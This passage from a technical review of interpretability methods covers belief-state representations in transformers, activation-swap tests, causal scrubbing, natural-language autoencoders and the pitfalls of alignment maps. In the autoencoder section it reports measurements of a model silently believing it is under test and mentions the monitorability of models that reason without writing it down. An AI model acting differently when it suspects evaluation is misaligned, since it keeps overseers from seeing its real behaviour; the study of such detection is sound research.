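The sum is only approximately right, because treating the tokens as separate pieces of evidence counts some of the evidence twice. With α = 0.6, seeing the first state's token once gives that state a probability of 0.60, which is exact. After the token appears twice, the sum gives 0.75, while the exact probability is 0.73. In a long run of the same token, the sum approaches 0.93, while the exact probability approaches 0.82.

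In the trained transformers, attention weights decayed with distance as predicted. The activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs, and the feed-forward update then transformed it into the fractal of exact beliefs. The match was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range.

The theory also predicts when a transformer will need more than one *attention head*, a component that computes one set of weights over earlier positions. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's effect should switch direction with every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head should not be able to reproduce this fully. Transformers with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and predicted less well, while those with two heads could combine a positive and a negative contribution. These tests covered only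 Mess3 and very small networks.

### Tracking several processes separately

A search state stores Pac-Man's position and the remaining pellets as separate variables, rather than using a variable for every combination. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, examined whether transformers also represent independent parts separately. They ran five independent processes in parallel and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the data to indicate that a token had parts.

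Each process has a three-dimensional state, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, two numbers are enough to describe the belief about it. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both methods predict equally well here, because once the observer has seen the tokens, knowing one process's state gives no information about the others.

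The transformers tracked the processes separately. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with theoretical figures of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones. Each process occupied its own roughly two-dimensional part of the residual stream, nearly at right angles to the others. The results were similar with activations of 480 numbers, which have room for all 242 dimensions of the joint beliefs.

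The researchers then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are real, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed near 10 when 20% of the tokens were random, but with more noise they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. A trained network can therefore merge histories that an ideal predictor would keep apart, and can continue to do so if it loses little predictive accuracy.

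Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this to interacting processes. They trained transformers on the outputs of simulated agents that respond to one another. For a pair of agents, linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Inserting a different belief about one agent moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied, measured by KL divergence. This didn't work for every process they tried.

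In a larger system of N agents arranged in a ring, representing separate beliefs takes 8N dimensions, while representing joint beliefs takes 9ᴺ − 1. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions the transformers used was within one of 8N.

Hiding part of the data can make the required internal state more complex, whereas dropping a variable from a search state makes that state simpler. In one system, an observer who saw both agents' outputs needed 8 dimensions, while one who saw only one agent's outputs needed about 22, because the observer's beliefs about the two agents were no longer independent. The trained transformers needed on average 16 dimensions with full data and 27 with one agent's outputs hidden.

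### Unseen sequences and pretrained models

The experiments so far tested networks on the same kind of sequence they were trained on. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether a network can also correctly group histories it hasn't seen in training. Their data consists of groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two show its effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p.

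Until the cause appears, an ideal predictor needs only the log-odds of the cause, ln(P(plus) / P(minus)), and a record of which variables have appeared. A plus effect adds ln(p / (1 − p)) to the log-odds, and a minus effect subtracts the same amount. If p is 0.9, one plus effect makes a plus cause 90% likely, and two make it about 99% likely. A plus and a minus cancel, so a history with plus for the first effect and minus for the second belongs in the same class as one with the values reversed.

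The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 parameters, on three alphabets with different values of p. In one alphabet, they withheld every case in which the cause came last. The KL divergence between the models' predictions and the ideal ones was about ten times the overall average for these cases, but the predictions were still far better than a random baseline. Swapping variables that should be interchangeable changed the predictions by no more than the models' ordinary error.

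*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. The researchers steered the content of generated documents with a hidden variable with eight states, then trained a model on those documents. Linear regression recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief. Because ordinary text already varies in the same ways, a control model also guessed the current state better than chance, but it represented the beliefs poorly.

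The broadest test used language models with no special training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes trained on the later part of the sequences recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. Probes trained on shuffled beliefs scored extremely low.

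The researchers also calculated how well the true next-token probabilities alone could predict the beliefs, to test whether the activations might encode only those probabilities. In two of the four HMM families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the probabilities did, so they contained additional information about the hidden state. In a third family the result depended on the HMM, and in Mess3 the comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

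The models didn't use all of this information. The largest Qwen model tested, with 9 billion parameters, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. In most cases, the researchers could make better predictions from the activations at intermediate layers than the model itself did.

Replacing the belief in the activations for the last ten letters usually shifted the next-token prediction to match the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. However, most belief changes also change the next-token forecast, so the forecast may account for the whole effect. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs without changing the forecast, and detected the change in later layers. They did not establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token, which are the only predictions that can differ between two histories with the same forecast.

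## Testing an equivalence by swapping internal states

Most of the evidence that transformers track belief states comes from probes. A successful probe shows that an activation contains a fact in a form the probe can extract, but later layers might not use that fact.

The toy network's output, max(0, h₁ + h₂), depends only on the sum of its two hidden numbers, but a linear probe can recover their difference exactly. Linear probes can also miss a distinction that affects the output. Suppose both numbers are always 0 or 1 and the network outputs max(0, h₁ − h₂) + max(0, h₂ − h₁), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no linear probe can classify all four states correctly. A more flexible probe would succeed here, but it could also compute facts from other information in the activation rather than read them directly.

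A linear probe can recover information that a network did not learn in training. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and used linear probes to recover the ideal observer's beliefs. When the tokens revealed the hidden state fairly well, the probes reached an R² of 0.925. But probes on an untrained transformer did almost as well. The KL divergence from the true beliefs was 0.029 for the trained network, 0.032 for the untrained one, and 0.027 for a probe that saw only the last four tokens and used no network. Recent tokens carry most of the information about the hidden state, and even layers with random weights pass some of it on.

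The shuffled-belief controls in Shai et al. and Balcells et al. cannot rule this out. The fractal in Shai et al. emerged gradually during training, which is better evidence that learning contributed.

### Exchanging states within and across classes

To find out whether a network uses a distinction, researchers have to change the activation and watch the output. A swap test of a proposed grouping goes as follows:

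1. Choose a layer and position, and propose classes of inputs whose activations there should be interchangeable.
2. Run the network on one input, the *recipient*, and record its output distribution.
3. Run it on another input, the *donor*, and copy the donor's activation into the recipient's run at the chosen place.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs.
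5. Repeat this for many pairs from the same class and many pairs from different classes, and compare the averages.

If the grouping is right, swapping internal states within a class changes the output very little, while swapping them across classes should change it noticeably for at least some continuations.

A recurrent network that checks whether binary numbers are divisible by 3 should group the digit sequences it has read by their remainder. Suppose it has read 101, which is 5 and leaves remainder 2. Replacing its hidden state with the one after 10, which also leaves remainder 2, should not change its answers, whatever digits follow. Replacing it with the state after 100, which is 4 and leaves remainder 1, should change some later answers. The network should still answer "no" immediately after this swap, because neither 4 nor 5 is divisible by 3. But if the next digit is 1, it should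 answer "yes", since 1001 is 9, whereas without the swap it should answer "no", since 1011 is 11. Testing only the immediate output would therefore wrongly suggest that remainders 1 and 2 can be merged.

If swapping the internal states of two inputs in the same class changes the output substantially, that counts against the merger, because the two states have different effects. A small change supports the merger only for the pairs and continuations tested, and only if the two inputs differ in the detail that the network supposedly ignores. For example, swapping the activations of two red cars can't show that a network ignores colour.

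Small changes in behaviour after swapping states across classes are harder to interpret. The classes may be finer than the distinctions the network uses, or the network may get the same information from somewhere else, as Qwen and Llama did in Ma and Rui's couplet experiments.

### Scoring the swaps

When a hypothesis takes the form of a simpler model, that model predicts the result of every swap. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the prediction is right:

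accuracy = swaps where the network's output matches the simpler model's ÷ all swaps.

For each swap, the simpler model also runs on the recipient's input, with the tested variable set to its value on the donor's input.

The network that returns the larger of two numbers shows why this test is stricter than checking accuracy. Its output is (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/2, where y₁ and y₂ hold the difference between the inputs and y₃ holds their sum. The simpler model, which keeps only whether x₁ is larger, gives the correct output for every input. The test takes the inputs (1, 2), (3, 2) and (7, 2) and swaps the pair (y₁, y₂) between each two of them, leaving y₃ unchanged.

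| Recipient | Donor | Network's output | Simpler model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | (7, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | (7, 2) | 5 | 3 |
| (7, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 2 |
| (7, 2) | (3, 2) | 5 | 7 |

The simpler model gets none of the six right. In the fourth and sixth rows, it wrongly predicts no change because the recipient and donor both count as "yes". A model that keeps the size of the difference between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|, and outputs (|x₁ − x₂| + x₁ + x₂)/2 gets all six right.

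A high score can be misleading if most swaps are within classes, where the correct prediction is that the output won't change. If nine out of ten swaps are within classes and the network doesn't use the swapped activation, the accuracy is still at least 90%. Reporting accuracy separately for swaps within and across classes avoids this problem. The score also depends on what counts as a match. If researchers compare only the most probable token, a swap can shift many probabilities without affecting the accuracy.

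Geiger and colleagues also define *distributed* interchange interventions, which can swap parts of an activation that don't correspond to a group of neurons. They translate the activation into other coordinates, replace some of those with the donor's, and translate the result back. In the two-number network with output max(0, h₁ + h₂), suitable coordinates are the sum and the difference. If the recipient is (3, 1) and the donor is (5, 1), swapping only the difference gives (4, 0), and the output stays at 4. Swapping only the sum gives (4, 2), and the output becomes 6, which is the donor's output. Replacing h₁ alone would have changed both coordinates, so it wouldn't have shown that only the sum affects the output. However, a high score is weaker evidence when researchers have more freedom to choose the coordinates.

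### Causal scrubbing

A hypothesis about a network often covers several activations at once. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test such a hypothesis as a whole. The method replaces each activation with one from another input, chosen at random from the inputs that the hypothesis treats as alike at that point. Activations that the hypothesis calls irrelevant can come from any input. If the hypothesis is correct, these replacements should preserve the network's behaviour as long as the hypothesised variables keep their values.

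For the network that compares two pairs of inputs, the hypothesis might be that one activation represents whether the first pair matches and another represents whether the second does. If the input is (1, 0) and (1, 1), the procedure can replace the first activation with its value on any input whose first pair differs, and the second with its value on any input whose second pair matches. These two replacements can come from different inputs. The procedure works backwards from the output, so it can also resample the earlier activations used to compute each of these, preserving the information they carry under the hypothesis. If the network's answers are as good as before, the hypothesis passes the test.

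Performance after a swap is usually averaged over many inputs, and errors can cancel in an average. Suppose a network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 after input A and 0.6 after input B, and the hypothesis is that A and B belong to one class. If the test swaps their activations and nothing else affects the prediction, the probability becomes 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. Average performance is unchanged, although both distributions have changed. Measuring each input separately reveals the error. If there is only one other possible word, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one is about 0.23 nats for A and 0.31 nats for B.

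Errors can also cancel inside the network. Suppose one activation holds p = c + n, another holds q = n, and the output is p − q. The output is always c, so it doesn't depend on n. With c = 5 and n = 2, the activations are 7 and 2. A donor with the same c and n = 9 has activations of 14 and 9. Replacing both activations leaves the output at 5, while replacing only p raises it to 12. Whether n appears to matter therefore depends on whether the test takes p and q from the same donor.

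Very fine groupings pass the test too easily. If every input is in its own class, each activation can only replace itself and performance cannot change, so the hypothesis is true but doesn't show which distinctions can be discarded. Scrubbing therefore needs a second comparison, such as swaps across classes, to show that the remaining distinctions are necessary. Random resampling will also seldom reveal a merger that causes an error on only one input in 10,000.

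### Swaps in a process with known states

Markovian Circuit Tracing applies the swap test where researchers know the true hidden states. The data come from HMMs with four hidden states and six tokens. All versions of the main benchmark use the same transition probabilities and differ only in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. In the easy version, three of the states each emit a characteristic token at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any token more than 25% of the time. A medium version lies between them.

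For each version, X trained five transformers from different random seeds, making 15 in all. Each had two layers and activations of 64 numbers, and processed sequences of 40 tokens. Training continued until the loss was within 0.02 of the best possible predictor's. X then divided the activations into four clusters using *K-means*, which places four centres so that the activations are as close as possible to their nearest centre. X matched the clusters to the hidden states using known labels, kept the clusters fixed, and ran all further tests on new sequences.

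The clusters can't match the hidden states perfectly, because the transformer has to predict each token before seeing it. In the easy version, even an ideal observer predicts the next state correctly only 56% of the time, and the clusters matched it 49% of the time. The clusters are best understood as groups of similar beliefs about the hidden state.

The swaps used up to 48 pairs of recipients and donors per seed. The table gives the average KL divergences for the swaps and then for a separate test of how the clusters follow one another.

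| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output, same cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change in output, different clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Difference between the two | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |
| Error in transitions, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Error in transitions, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Error in transitions, shuffled clusters | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

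Swapping states between clusters changed the output about 27 times as much as swapping them within a cluster in the easy version, 11 times as much in the medium one and 3 times as much in the hard one. In the hard version the difference was tiny, though it was positive for all five seeds.

Part of this decline comes from the processes rather than the networks. The KL divergence between the token distributions of the first two hidden states is about 2.5 in the easy version and about 0.07 in the hard version. Even a network that represented the exact state and used it fully would therefore change its output much less in the hard version.

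K-means also favours a positive result because it groups nearby activations, so a donor from the same cluster is usually closer to the recipient than one from another cluster. If a network's output varies smoothly with its activation, closer donors will change the output less on average, whether or not the clusters have sharp boundaries. Comparing donors from inside and outside the cluster at equal distances from the recipient would show whether cluster membership has an effect beyond distance.

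In a second test, X replaced an activation with the average activation of a cluster and compared the output with the exact token distribution of the corresponding hidden state. In the easy version, the divergence fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right cluster's average and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one. In the hard version, the right and wrong averages gave almost the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228. An average can also be unlike any activation the network normally produces. Swapping activations between real inputs mostly avoids this problem.

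These tests concern the output, but a grouping should also preserve the transitions between states, as a bisimulation does. X therefore counted how often each cluster followed each other cluster and compared these frequencies with the true transition probabilities between hidden states. In the easy version, the average divergence was 0.114, far below the 0.379 for shuffled clusters. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that the network had learned a four-state machine.

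However, the untrained network scored 0.120, and the difference from the trained one was within the margin of error. Its random layers were enough to sort the activations into clusters that follow one another in roughly the right way. Training clearly helped only in the medium version, where it reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221. In the hard version, the trained network did no better than random labels.

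The clusters weren't exact states even in the easy version. If they had been, earlier clusters would not have helped predict the next one once the present cluster was known. Knowing the present cluster raised the average log-probability of the next by 0.104, and knowing the previous cluster as well raised it by another 0.011.

X reports results from an untrained control network for probes and transitions but not for swaps, so we don't know how much of the easy network's swap effect comes from training. The medium version provides the best evidence for a learned grouping, since the swaps, the cluster averages and the comparison with the untrained network all support it. A second set of rules for moving between states produced the same decline from the easy version to the hard one.

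The models are very small, the data is synthetic, and K-means was given the correct number of states. The activations also appear to come from the last layer, where a swap can affect only the next token, so the test would not have distinguished two states that differ only in their effects on later tokens. X concludes that the experiments do not support the claim that large language models work as state machines.

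### A written description as a grouping

For a large language model, nobody has a list of true hidden states to compare clusters against. One alternative is to describe an activation in words, for example "a comic verse about a rabbit, with the next line about to begin". If we use the description in place of the activation, we treat all activations with the same description as one class and assume that whatever the description omits can be discarded.

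*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines the *extension* of a description c as the set of activations of which it is true. The informativeness of c is −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the probability that a random activation belongs to that set. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so its informativeness is 0. Since many descriptions are true of the same activation, their extensions overlap and don't by themselves form equivalence classes. To group activations into classes, we need a rule that assigns one description to each activation, as φ assigns one search state to each world state.

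If a description of an activation includes everything that affects the output, replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the description alone should leave the output unchanged. This is a swap in which the donor activation comes from text instead of another input.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to make this round trip. A *verbalizer* turns an activation h from the model under study into a few short paragraphs of text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries written by Claude and then train together to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The score is the *fraction of variance explained*:

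FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation).

A score of 0 is equivalent to always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is perfect reconstruction. The trained pairs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries alone.

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't mean that 60 to 80% of the model's behaviour survives. In the two-number network with output max(0, h₁ + h₂), suppose 90% of the variance lies along the difference h₁ − h₂ and 10% along the sum. A description that gives only the exact difference has an FVE of 0.9, but its reconstructions produce the same output for every input, while one that gives only the sum has an FVE of 0.1 and its reconstructions always produce the correct output.

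To measure behaviour, researchers have to put the reconstruction into the model. They commonly do this with *sparse autoencoders*, which rebuild an activation from a few directions in a long learned list. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines the share of predictive performance recovered as

(L_mean − L_rebuilt) / (L_mean − L_original),

where each L is the model's average loss when predicting the next token. L_original is the loss with the original activations, L_rebuilt with the reconstructions, and L_mean with the mean activation in every position. If these are 3, 3.5 and 8, the share is 90%. Since this compares average losses, errors can cancel just as in causal scrubbing, and *SharedSAE* also measures the KL divergence at each position.

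The behavioural evidence for text descriptions is less systematic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The text description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the original activation. When the addition was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method succeeded about half the time, and some completions were odd.

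Replacing the activation is closer to a swap test. When the researchers substituted the reconstruction from the edited text, rescaled to the original activation's length, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. In Haiku 3.5, the same substitution consistently produced "mouse" when the reconstruction was for the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning. Opus 4.6 may rely on a different layer or on several positions, or the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate. Even success with an edited word would show only that the word's content has an effect. Showing that everything missing from the description can be discarded would require an unedited reconstruction to leave the model's outputs unchanged across many prompts and continuations.

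### Descriptions that identify an activation but omit what matters

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, by Chalnev, describes a similar method developed independently for the open model Qwen3-8B. Its reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means two activations point in the same direction. For 95.7% of activations, the reconstruction was closer to its own original than to any of the 999 others in the pool.

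The descriptions nevertheless left out facts that the activations contained. A probe on the activation identified the language of the text with 99.5% accuracy, while a language model that read the description was right 50.7% of the time, about chance. Including other languages in the training data raised this to 78.5%. A model that continues French text in French has to distinguish it from English, so a description that omits the language doesn't show that the model ignores it. In simple arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the answer's first digit, but only 52% of the descriptions contained it.

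Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Denamganaï tested this on one released verbalizer and reconstructor, using the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The original descriptions fitted better than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but better than versions that differed in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons of the second kind and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Paraphrasing the descriptions with an independent model caused very little loss, so the result doesn't stem from a private code between the verbalizer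 and the reconstructor.

A correct grouping can still be given the wrong name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to measure how often Opus 4.6 believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. The measure rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing how artificial the prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way. Swaps could show that two activations are interchangeable, but not whether their group represents test awareness, artificiality or benchmark format.

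A verbalizer may also add information. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) warns that a verbalizer may recover a person's name from the activation and supply that person's country from its own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input in the descriptions, although claims about general themes were more reliable than those about details. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to determine whether a particular claim was true.

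More training doesn't reliably solve these problems. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training to reconstruct activations makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained 12 such systems on Qwen3-8B. All their measures improved early in training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and less useful for dating prose. The descriptions did reveal things Qwen3-8B could not report well itself. It was better at guessing a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay.

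Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, which tested whether several methods of interpreting activations, including these descriptions, could predict if an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than a method that used only the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this may be because activations carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, researchers have to run the edited prompt, or make the swap, to find out whether the model ignores the difference.

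Anthropic already uses such descriptions when it audits models before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat their descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

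## When any network can be matched to any algorithm

A programmer chooses and names the variables of a search state, but a researcher studying a network has to choose a function, called an *alignment map*, that reads the variables from an activation. The map turns the activation into another list of the same length, in which certain entries stand for variables of a simpler model. It must be invertible because a distributed swap ends by converting the altered list back into an activation. A simple example is the rotation that separated the sum from the difference in the two-number network.

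Researchers usually train the map. In the standard method, *distributed alignment search*, they choose which entries will stand for each variable, and a training procedure then adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's. They take success as evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under five assumptions, every network matches every algorithm for the same task if the map can be any invertible function.

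### What the proof assumes

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Finite texts meet this condition.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for at least one activation.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
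- The network solves the task.

The map is powerful because of the second assumption, which transformers with random weights almost always meet. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, whether or not later layers use that information. The third assumption can fail in language models, whose vocabularies are much larger than the dimension of their activations, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

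### A map that supplies the answer

Suppose a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Its hidden state is a pair of numbers. The first is already the output. The second, 2x₁ + x₂, encodes the input, but the later layers ignore it. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the states (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3).

An analyst proposes that this state holds a variable v, equal to x₁, which the network then compares with x₂. Ordinary swaps refute this, because swapping the first number transfers the donor's whole answer and swapping the second changes nothing.

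Suppose an alignment map sends the four states to (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so that either entry alone identifies the input. The first entry will stand for v. If the donor is 10 and the recipient is 00, the swap produces (2, 0), a pair that no input produces. The map must send this pair back to some hidden state, and the analyst can choose which. The donor has v = 1 and the recipient has x₂ = 0, so the algorithm's answer is 1. The analyst therefore chooses the state (1, 120). The later layers output the 1, and the 120 only keeps the map invertible.

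| Recipient | Donor | Pair after swap | State chosen by the analyst | Network's output | Algorithm's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | (2, 0) | (1, 120) | 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 110) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | (2, 3) | (0, 123) | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 01 | (1, 3) | (1, 113) | 1 | 1 |

All twelve swaps between different inputs can give the correct result in this way. The analyst compares v with x₂ when filling in the table, so the comparison is part of the map. To match the same network to an algorithm that stores x₂ instead, the analyst need only change the first number in eight of the twelve chosen states.

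The proof by Sutter and colleagues builds a map between any network and algorithm that meet its assumptions, one layer at a time. Only countably many activations need labels, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation a list of numbers in which every entry identifies it. Swapping entries between lists produces a mixed list that still contains everything needed to work out the algorithm's answer. The map translates this mixed list into an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. Enough such activations exist because a network's output varies continuously, so any activation that clearly produces an output has uncountably many others around it that produce the same output.

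This trick does not work when whole activations are swapped. If every entry comes from the donor, translating the list back returns the donor's original activation, whatever the map. One can therefore test whether two whole activations are interchangeable without assuming anything about how the network encodes its variables. The theorem undermines narrower claims, such as that part of an activation represents one variable, or that the network merges some of that variable's values.

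### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that suitable maps exist, but not that training can find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, one that rotates them, and a flexible non-linear one built from an invertible neural network.

The first task was the same-or-different comparison of two pairs of objects. On a small trained network, rotations matched the network to an algorithm that checks each pair separately, but the match became much worse at the third layer. Non-linear maps gave a nearly perfect match at every layer. An analyst who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer held the two comparisons in usable form. Even on networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80%.

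The second task was indirect object identification. After a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

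A random model doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It can still score 100% because the measure counts only runs altered by a swap, and the map can make those runs produce the right answers. If the donor and recipient were the same input, the map would return the original activation, and the model would give its original, usually wrong, answer. Comparing the algorithm with the model's unaltered outputs would reveal the mismatch.

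Simpler maps worked better as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

This suggests that training makes the variable easier to read, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalise that intuition. In what they call the *non-linear representation dilemma*, linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps allow any network to be matched to any algorithm. Analysts have no principle for choosing a point between these extremes.

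### Restricting the map to linear functions

Most researchers in this field allow only linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses linear distributed alignment search to look for variables. It also notes that some networks store a variable as an angle or a length rather than as a direction.

The restriction to linear maps blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map applies one formula to all activations and cannot store a separate answer for each mixed list. Another reason for the restriction is that information a linear function can read is probably easy for later parts of a network to read, as Geiger and colleagues point out. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks did.

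However, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. They start with a grammar rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

Suppose a model's state has two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and no later layer uses it. The second, n, sets the verb, which is singular if n is negative and plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are

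u = (g + n)/√2 and v = (n − g)/√2.

If we replace the value of u for "the man" with the value for "the woman", translating back gives n = 0.5, and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives n = −1.5, and the verb stays singular. Gender appears to control the verb in these swaps only because the new coordinate combines an unused direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

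The paper calls such a combination a *parasite feature*. It proves that an invertible linear map can create one whenever the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second steers the output strongly enough. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, rotations alone had some effect on the verb, but not consistently. Adding an invertible linear change to only two of the rotated coordinates made the effect strong.

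The gender rule is implausible, and unaltered sentences refute it. The paper's second case is more worrying, because the variable is plausible and the model does solve the task. Adding 27 and 64 to get 91 involves carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. The sum 18 + 11 has a carry of 0, so copying that value into the first sum should change 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to locate a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations, but Sutter and colleagues found a map of the slightly larger kind that produced the expected changes.

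They then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. The model therefore hardly needed these dimensions for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. They could also use the same distinction between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10. These results don't rule out a real carry variable, which Llama might store non-linearly.

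Another warning sign is geometric. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. But when the researchers mapped a genuine rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the unaltered activations already lay in the regions that produced the right verb.

Researchers disagree about whether such combinations are always mistakes. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in which one of the two directions has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a real variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* accepts that using an ignored direction isn't an error in itself, but objects to combining two causally unrelated directions.

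### Simple maps and unseen inputs

An analyst could allow non-linear maps but penalise complicated ones. The results over the course of training support this, since a map with eight layers fits a random model, while a trained model needs fewer layers. But setting the penalty means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, and there is no theory for deciding that. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same debate about probes. Those researchers proposed limits on how much a probe could memorise, trade-off curves and measures of description length, but never settled the matter.

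A penalty would also do little against parasite features, because the map used to find the carry in Llama differs from a rotation by a two-by-two matrix, which adds only four numbers.

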